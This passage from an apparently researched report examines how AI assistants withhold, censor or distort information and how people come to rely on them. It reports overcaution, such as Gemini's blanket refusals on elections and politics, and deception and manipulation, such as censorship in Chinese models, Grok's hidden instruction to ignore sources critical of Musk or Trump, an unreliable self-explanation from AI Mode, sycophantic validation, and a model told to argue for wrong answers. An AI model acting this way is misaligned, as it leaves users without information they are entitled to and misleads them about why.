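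The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models were more evasive in Chinese. They deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for example by giving heavily qualified advice, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would therefore underestimate how much the models withheld from Chinese speakers.

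The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) and found that it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI measured agreement with official positions, but a model can leave out a lot of information without endorsing any of those positions.

Overall refusal rates can also obscure which subjects a model refuses to discuss. In tests based on Wikipedia articles, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rates fell between those of the two OpenAI models, but the subjects it refused included freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals.

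*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates censorship from general caution by testing 19 models on 50 factual claims that are critical of China, such as that the Tiananmen protests were violently suppressed. Ten models helped with these claims almost as often as with harmless political claims, with a drop of under 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims critical of China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals reflected caution about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to political censorship.

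### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese state sets many of the limits that these studies found, and companies decide how to enforce them. According to Pan and Xu, the country's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. A total of 238 services registered in 2024.

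Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models so they don't produce it. The regulator ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 and reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material. Its inspectors look for a high rate of "appropriate" answers to sensitive questions, which may be one reason R1 so often gave official text instead of refusing.

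Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that the rules cause the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect and refused less than the later Chinese models, but its academic origins could also explain the difference.

Users revealed DeepSeek's handling of Tiananmen by reporting R1's refusals, which researchers then studied systematically. Outsiders do not know who at the company chose the wording or the list of subjects. Later versions were not necessarily more open. In December 2025, CAISI described an update, R1-0528, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

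Filters meant for political content can also block ordinary questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. They warn that foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may pass on these restrictions without realising it.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sorts AI applications by risk and requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", according to Noels and colleagues. A developer might respond by filtering more, but the Act does not require developers to promote a state ideology.

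### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The technology site eWeek reports that a user discovered this after asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and which instructions it was following.

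Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, saying the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He also wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point". This account of who made the decision depends on the company's own statements.

According to The Decoder (2025), Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed the instruction after users complained. Futurism's *Get Grokked* later found no such instruction, and Grok again said Musk was often identified as a major spreader of disinformation.

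Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the value of letting users read Grok's instructions. This access did help outsiders find the problem within about a week of Grok 3's release, but users who only read an answer couldn't tell that sources were missing. Public instructions also don't stop a company from adding new ones that affect how the chatbot treats sources. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

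### Google's limits on election questions

In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit Gemini's answers about elections, and by March 2024 it had done so in the United States and India. Its stated reason was "an abundance of caution", according to Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. The Daily Upside's *Google Won’t Let You Ask Gemini AI About Upcoming Elections* suggests that Google may also have wanted to avoid legal trouble. In February 2024, it had clashed with the Indian government over an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google later applied election restrictions to AI Overviews and other products.

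The limits covered much more than voting. Asked about the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, Gemini replied that it couldn't discuss "elections and political figures right now" and suggested Google Search. A spokesperson told Fox Business that Gemini was responding as intended (*Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, 2024). Gemini also refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. In March 2025, Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among the subjects Gemini avoided.

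Google has since changed its policy, and Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *AI Election Policy* that Gemini now answers election questions. In September 2026, Google announced tools that would give people polling locations, registration deadlines and live results in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

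Some of Google's AI answers about elections became less informative. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of common voter questions, found that around 2 February Google AI began to replace its written summaries with lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 sources, and 55.6% of them mentioned the state's official election website. The lists averaged 9.6 sources but never recommended an official site. Spot checks suggested that Google AI still wrote summaries on other subjects, so the change may have been a deliberate limit on election answers.

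On 28 October 2026, less than a week before the midterm elections, Google's AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. In tests for TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026), it pointed to government records, while Gemini correctly answered that Joe Biden had won. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* reports that Trump had boasted of his influence over Google 11 days earlier, but gives no evidence that the boast and AI Mode's response were connected.

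When challenged, AI Mode gave "safety filters" as the reason for its reply, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the real cause. Google blamed a "technical gap" in how its systems verify election results and said the same problem affected answers about the 2022 Senate races. Playtech's *Gafa Google AI Mode* (2026) later found that AI Mode gave the correct answer. While the problem lasted, users couldn't tell whether the reply came from a fault or a policy.

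### When filtering is justified

Some filtering has a strong justification. Naseh and colleagues use "global censorship" for refusals that major models share, such as those about building weapons, producing child sexual abuse material or breaking into computer systems. They use "local censorship" for refusals that reflect one developer's policies or ideology. Researchers who ignore this distinction can mistake safety rules for political ones. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics, but many of those prompts asked for something harmful. The number of companies that follow a rule doesn't determine whether it is justified, though.

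Filters can also protect people from false accusations. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person could damage their reputation and expose its developer to a defamation claim. A rule against unsupported accusations would prevent some of this harm, but a ban on all questions about politicians would also hide well-documented facts.

The case for limiting election answers depends on how often they are wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on October 2026 tests of seven AI products. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, and ChatGPT's about a tenth of the time. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may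 have been inactive because part of the testing used its programming interface. The researchers said they had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found similar results.

States United, by contrast, found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI in early 2026. It tested fewer products, in only three states. Many answers were incomplete, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Because reliability varies so much between products and questions, a company could reasonably send voters to an official site for deadlines while still answering who won a past election.

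Even a justified filter can leave people worse informed than they realise if nobody tells them about it. Gemini's refusals in 2024 were too broad, but users could see them and were told where else to look. Grok's instruction concerned its owner's reputation and left no sign in the answers. A company can disclose that it has withheld something, and why, without revealing the dangerous material.

Published policies would also help users tell whether an assistant withheld an answer because of a rule or a fault. Prem and Kshirsagar found no AI-specific election policies for Meta AI, Grok or Microsoft's Copilot.

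People also need a way to challenge a filter that is wrong. xAI and Google both corrected their systems after users complained on social media. Such complaints can work when the question is about Elon Musk or a presidential election, but someone who can't get an answer about a local official is unlikely to attract the same attention.

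## Do people who get an AI answer end up seeing less?

People who get an AI answer open fewer web pages, but they do not necessarily see a narrower range of information, because the answer also gives them information, often from several sources. Most studies of people's behaviour count only the pages they open. In a large experiment at *The Washington Post* that also counted the topics in the AI answers, readers came across more topics with the answers than without them.

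### Fewer clicks from Google

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

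These figures do not show that the Overviews caused the difference, because Google does not add them at random. They appeared more often for long queries and for questions. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe in pregnancy may want only a short answer, while someone who types the name of their bank wants to reach its website. The first person might click less even without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and the differences remained, but they could not adjust for what people wanted. They also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the Overview that the researchers recorded.

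A later experiment shows that Overviews do reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had about 1,000 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. When Google produced an Overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Overviews thus cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any outside click from 54% to 72%. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups behaved alike.

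Agarwal and Sen have since revised the paper. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, the revised estimate is 39.8%, and people's behaviour reversed when the researchers swapped the groups. The losses were concentrated in searches for information rather than for a particular website or product. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, says that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", visits that people quickly abandon. The revised paper reports no sign of this. About four in ten clicks led back to the results page whether or not people saw Overviews, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

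People who saw Overviews opened about 23 fewer pages per 100 searches than people who didn't, but they had 100 summaries to read. Click counts alone cannot show which group came across more information.

People's satisfaction cannot show this either. The two groups were equally satisfied with their searches and found information equally easily, but the survey asked for general impressions and did not test what people had learned. It therefore cannot establish Radsch's (2026) conclusion, in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, that Overviews give users nothing, or show that the people who saw Overviews missed nothing. More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. If people can lose the summary from about 40% of their searches without noticing, they are unlikely to notice when a summary leaves out a caveat.

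### How Google's AI search has changed since 2025

Overviews have become more common, appearing on 18% of searches in the March 2025 panel and about 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, although the two groups of people were different. At the 42% rate, the drop in clicks across all searches, including those without an Overview, is roughly 15%. The drop would grow if Google showed Overviews more often.

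The effect on English Wikipedia was smaller when Overviews were new. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* reports that the latest version of the paper puts the loss of visits at about 5%, down from about 15% in an earlier version that used different data. Some of the lost visitors probably still read Wikipedia material in Google's summaries.

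Some websites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found a positive effect on engagement with Reddit. Another website opted out of Google's AI features to test their effect, and the features were estimated to have sent it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). People sometimes follow the links in AI answers, but one site's result is weak evidence about the web as a whole.

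Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* describes a second randomised experiment, in which Wang, Gleason and colleagues tested Google's conversational AI Mode. They tracked the searches of 1,100 people for seven days. One group used Google as normal, one had its searches redirected to AI Mode, and one had its Overviews hidden. Hiding Overviews again led to more clicks, even though the extension hid only 51.1% of the Overviews because Google changed its page code during the study.

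People sent to AI Mode clicked through to websites less and were less satisfied with Google. More of them also tried Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, some people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. People can evidently avoid an AI system they dislike, but both experiments forced AI Mode on people, and those who choose it have less reason to leave.

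### Sessions without any other browsing

People who use a separate assistant such as ChatGPT need not see a results page at all. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied a panel of people in the United States and Great Britain whose browsers recorded their assistant conversations, searches and page visits in February 2026. They grouped each person's activity into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity. For the average user, 34.1% of sessions with an assistant included no search and no other web page. In the same users' sessions with a search engine but no assistant, 19.5% included no page beyond the search results. Among people who had both kinds of session, the gap was 13 percentage points.

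The comparison may understate the difference, because an assistant session counted as having outside activity if it included a search, while a search session had to include a visit to another page. Some of the searches also probably produced an Overview that made a click unnecessary.

Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. They do not disclose the size of the panel, which they call commercially sensitive. Their figures depend heavily on the method and the people studied. When they counted every session equally, the share of sessions without outside browsing was 46.9% if 15 minutes of inactivity ended a session and 29.2% if 60 minutes did. For the average user, the share was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Great Britain. The gap between assistants and search engines appeared in both countries and again in March, so it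 is more reliable than either percentage.

A session without browsing does not necessarily mean that someone got an answer and stopped looking for information. They may have only asked the assistant to shorten an email, or they may have looked something up on a phone, where the software did not record the assistant's app. Iannelli and Ai also found web activity before the first message in 51.9% of assistant sessions. Some of these people may have read several pages about ibuprofen and then asked ChatGPT to explain them, although the timing alone does not show that the pages and the conversation were about the same topic.

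### What people open from ChatGPT, and whether they stop searching

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used a larger set of browsing records, from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

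A ChatGPT session can contain several questions, so counting by question would make the gap wider. But ChatGPT answered many requests without searching the web, and those requests may not have called for a website. Shi and colleagues could not see what people asked. When they compared sessions in which the same household was browsing similar websites at the time, the gap barely changed, but this matches tasks only roughly.

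Compared with clicks from Google, a larger share of clicks from ChatGPT went to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points) and academic research (by 5.4 points), and a smaller share went to social media (by 15.7 points).

Across all households, clicks from ChatGPT were also spread more evenly among websites than clicks from Google. On an index that is 0 when every website gets the same number of clicks and 1 when one website gets them all, ChatGPT scored 0.0055 and Google 0.0191. But within a single household, ChatGPT's clicks were no more spread out than Google's, and in weeks when a household followed at least five links from each service, ChatGPT's were more concentrated (0.107 against Google's 0.075). Different households seem to have gone to different specialist sites. This pattern is the reverse of the earlier ibuprofen example, in which each of ten people saw more but the group saw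 less.

Lower click rates would matter less if people kept using search engines alongside ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues compared 1,008 households that began to use ChatGPT regularly with others that began later. The new users' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about nine a week in the first four weeks, from an average of 35. By weeks 20 to 30, they had fallen by about 14 a week, or 39%. The households chose when to start, and whatever prompted them, perhaps a new job or a course, may explain part of the change.

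A better test came on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini. The first group then used ChatGPT more, but the study detected no overall change in their conventional searches. Households that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of about 36%. The estimate for heavier searchers was an increase, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change. An earlier version of the study, which PPC Land covered in July 2026, gave an overall fall of 9.4%, but the November version omits that figure.

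ChatGPT may be replacing more searches now. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google.

### The Washington Post experiment

All these studies treat an answer that nobody clicks as containing no information, but *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts the answers as well as the articles. It analyses an experiment with 37,561 readers that *The Washington Post* ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before the newspaper launched an AI search feature.

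When a reader first searched the site, the *Post* assigned them to one of two groups. The control group of 26,639 readers saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both versions searched the same archive, so the control group shows what readers would have seen without the AI answers.

Lee and colleagues used a program to sort the archive's 370,654 articles into 58 topics, such as immigration, gun violence and the Supreme Court. An article could belong partly to several topics. The researchers then added up the topics of everything a reader opened and every AI answer the site displayed.

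They used the Hill-Shannon formula to calculate an effective number of topics from these totals, so that four equally read topics count as 4. They defined "shared information" as material on the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group.

| | Control group | AI group, articles and answers | AI group, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
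| Effective topics across the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Average share of a reader's material on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

With AI answers, the average reader saw about one more effective topic, and the group as a whole covered a slightly wider range. Shared information per reader rose by 69% because readers received more of almost everything, not because they were all reading the same things. Material on the other 44 topics rose by even more, about 95%.

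Readers in the AI group made 29% more searches, averaging 2.26 each compared with 1.75. The next table shows what readers did right after a search.

| Next action | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article that the AI answer cited | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
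| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

As on Google, people opened fewer articles per search, in this case 19% fewer. But they searched more often, so each reader opened about 5% more articles in total. Counting only clicks per search would have suggested that readers were seeing less.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that AI answers narrow what people see. Readers in the AI group did not cover fewer topics, and the group did not converge on the most popular ones. We would expect at least one of these if the claim were true. The results also held when Lee and colleagues left out political topics, an important check because the experiment ran through a presidential election.

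### How far the result reaches

The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. Lee and colleagues gave each displayed answer the same weight as a whole article, whether or not anyone read it. On this measure, readers in the AI group consumed 82% more information, but measured in words the increase was 14%, because the answers came to 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 words of articles. Readers probably looked at the answers, since their time on search pages rose from 105 to 167 seconds. When the researchers counted each answer as half an article, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.61 topics per reader.

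The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, weighting every article equally. This could exaggerate the range of topics, because AI systems often draw unevenly on the sources they cite. A blend of five articles will usually cover more topics than any one of them, even if the answer took nearly everything from the first. As a check, Lee and colleagues estimated the topics from the text of the answers, and the gain grew to 4.22. That supports the direction of the result, but such a large change shows that the figure depends heavily on the method. Rerunning the topic program with a different random starting point reduced the gain to 0.32.

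The per-reader topic scores also cover only people with at least two articles or answers. Because answers counted, 61% of the AI group qualified, compared with 30% of the control group. The qualifying readers in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The results for searches and shared information include everyone, so they do not have this problem.

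When only articles are counted, the average reader's range was practically the same in both groups, at 4.58 and 4.61 topics, so the AI answers account for nearly all of the broadening per reader. Someone who thinks a two-sentence mention of a topic hardly counts as reading about it could reasonably conclude that the answers made no difference, but even then the experiment found no narrowing. The margin of error for the difference runs from 0.10 fewer topics to 0.16 more, so a large loss is unlikely.

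Random assignment may have been imperfect. The *Post* did not disclose its assignment code, the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

A more serious limit is that the experiment measured topics, not viewpoints or claims. Five articles that agree about immigration score the same as five that disagree. Lee and colleagues warn that summaries can leave out qualifications, favour particular accounts or obscure disagreement. An answer about taking ibuprofen in pregnancy would score no lower if it left out the stage at which the advice changes.

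Other evidence suggests that variety within a topic can fall. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared the text of AI and traditional results in a collection of 2.8 million searches from 2024 and 2025, and found that the AI results were less varied in every category of information. The comparison did not measure what people read.

The experiment also covered only one newspaper's archive, so it cannot show whether AI answers make people rely on fewer publishers. Readers' extra searches led to more *Post* articles, but on Google or ChatGPT, extra searches might only lead to more AI answers. Agarwal and Sen also found that people made about as many Google searches with Overviews as without them. AI answers may encourage exploration more on a news site, where people are often browsing, than on a search engine, where they often want one fact.

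## When does relying on an assistant become hard to correct?

Relying on an assistant becomes hard to correct when the user gets no sign from outside the conversation that an answer was wrong or incomplete. In experiments, people often follow wrong answers they could have caught with a little arithmetic, and they mostly learn to distrust a bad assistant only when someone shows them the right answers. There is much less evidence that people rely on assistants increasingly over time. Some reliance is sensible, because a person who knows less than a source usually does better by trusting it.

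### When trusting the source is the better bet

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies what philosophers call the track-record argument to AI systems. According to this argument, if a source reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by adopting its view, and mixing in their own judgement could make them less accurate.

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The assistant alone is right on 27% of questions and the user alone on 7%, so they disagree on 34%. A user who always adopts the assistant's answer scores 90%, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements scores 80%.

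The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strict version of this idea, the pre-emption thesis. As Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the thesis holds that a trusted authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of being added to it. Defenders of the rival "total evidence" view reply that people should give the authority's word heavy weight but consider it together with whatever else they know. In the example, a user who could recognise the 7% of questions on which they were right and the assistant was wrong would score 97%. Which view is better therefore depends partly on how well people can recognise those cases.

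Lange defends the total evidence view and argues that the usual objections to pre-emption apply with more force to AI. A layperson may know things an authority doesn't, and users may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons. People also find it hard to reassess a bad authority they have learned to trust, especially if its answers express no uncertainty. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to work from.

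Those last two objections are weaker against chatbots that express doubt and explain their answers. However, Lack and colleagues point out that the reasoning a chatbot displays may not reflect how it produced the answer. They argue that such displays make the chatbot look like a mind worth deferring to, though their paper is conceptual and does not test this on users.

Under Lange's account, a user should withhold or reconsider trust in any of four situations:

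- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers, so in everyday use the two views differ mainly in when a person may stop deferring. Lange thinks few current AI systems are reliable enough to justify this default. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job and have gone through rigorous clinical testing. A general assistant takes questions on almost anything, so it is hard for a user to know whether a particular question falls within its reliable range.

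### Why omissions are harder to catch than errors

All four of Lange's conditions depend on information that the answer may not contain. This is a bigger problem for omissions than for errors. If an assistant gets the size of a government grant wrong, anyone who looks up the grant will find the mistake, but if it never mentions the grant, the user has no claim to look up. The factual sycophant described earlier is hard to detect for the same reason, since every fact it reports is true.

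An omission can also shape what the user asks next. Suppose ten considerations matter to a household thinking of replacing its gas boiler with a heat pump. The assistant covers four: purchase price, running costs, grants and noise. It leaves out insulation, radiator size, space for a hot-water tank, the electricity tariff, planning rules and the boiler's remaining life.

The user asks a follow-up question about grants. If the reply covers only grants, the user learns more about one consideration but still knows of only four of the ten. The user can ask about the other three by name, but won't learn of a fifth as long as every reply stays on its subject. If the reply happens to mention that the grant requires good insulation, the user knows of five. The user may learn about the other five only from an outside source, such as an installer who looks at the radiators.

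Real conversations are less rigid than this. Replies often bring up new points, and a user can ask what else they should consider without knowing anything about heat pumps. But asking helps only a user who suspects that something is missing, as with the physicists and poets.

### Following wrong answers

Experiments on reliance have mostly tested wrong answers, which should be easier for users to catch than missing information because a wrong answer is there to be checked. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, and stays in charge of the reasoning.

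In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

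People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of that influence. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

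These two figures average about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. That fits the track-record argument, and an assistant that was right more often would have helped them more. But their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. It did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

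Shaw and Nave then tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. In an online experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback because the same people received both.

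An assistant's advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate. Without the advice, someone might have said "I don't know" and looked for another source.

### How people learn to distrust an assistant

Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon stops believing the display because they can see when each cycle actually ends. Someone who asks a chatbot about history or a family dispute may never find out that its answer was wrong.

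*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Students answered 30 difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Only some of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

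The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the experiments on questions students were unsure about, the assistant was right about half the time. In the experiment on questions they were sure about, the student's first answer was always correct and the assistant was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
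|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Unsure students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken somewhat more often, but they followed it just as much. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, instead of waiting for an assistant to earn it.

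Feedback on past answers protects people from a source that is usually wrong, but it can make them more likely to accept a rare mistake from one that is usually right. Students who had seen that the assistant was right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had the same assistant without feedback.

The opening conversations were about questions on which students felt sure. In the first one, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Even without feedback, some students could evidently recognise a bad argument on a subject they knew something about. They lost this advantage on the questions they were least sure of, which are the ones people are most likely to take to an assistant.

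The study's design probably exaggerates the danger from ordinary assistants, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They also told students not to use outside sources such as Google. In everyday use, people can look things up, although few open the sources an AI answer cites.

### Does reliance grow?

To show that reliance grows, researchers have to observe the same people repeatedly, because a person who follows a wrong answer today will not necessarily follow more of them next month. The few studies that have tracked people over time give mixed results.

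*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which looks more like a single shift than a growing habit. It came mainly from feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful and pleasant, not from greater certainty.

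In a 2024 experiment, participants were asked to use AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. Neither of the experiment's two groups reported a measurable increase in dependency, according to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a follow-up with the same participants. Five weeks may be too short to show an increase, and people may not notice their own dependency.

People may become less able to check what an assistant tells them, even if they don't consult it more often. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to a decline in students' retention of mathematics. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. When they judged new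 items alone straight after a session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

This is weak evidence that the chatbot eroded their skill. Everyone in the study used it, so there was no comparison group, and each of these tests had only four new items. Participants' unaided accuracy before each session also did not change significantly.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 but did not follow individuals. The conversations were with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers work. The researchers looked for cases in which an assistant could distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. They did not count deference alone. A Claude model rated the conversations,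 and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since people who adopt a false belief often don't realize that anything went wrong.

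These distortions most often arose when Claude validated what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Users seldom checked their beliefs against other evidence, and most of the patterns the researchers identified got worse as the conversation went on. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so user ratings will not reliably reveal the problem.

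In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have begun to rely on Claude more, the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to mention personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a person who kept relying on a language model even though they could describe accurately what was happening. The person, who was the study's main researcher, had set up the model with detailed instructions and personal material to help regulate their own thinking. Within 48 hours, they were handing decisions to the model and using its text to answer critics. They recovered only after someone else interrupted them and they took medication to sleep. The researcher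 has bipolar I disorder, and Cheng and Song acknowledge that a hypomanic episode could explain some or all of this behaviour. This single case cannot show how often the same thing happens to other people.

### What happens when a user disagrees

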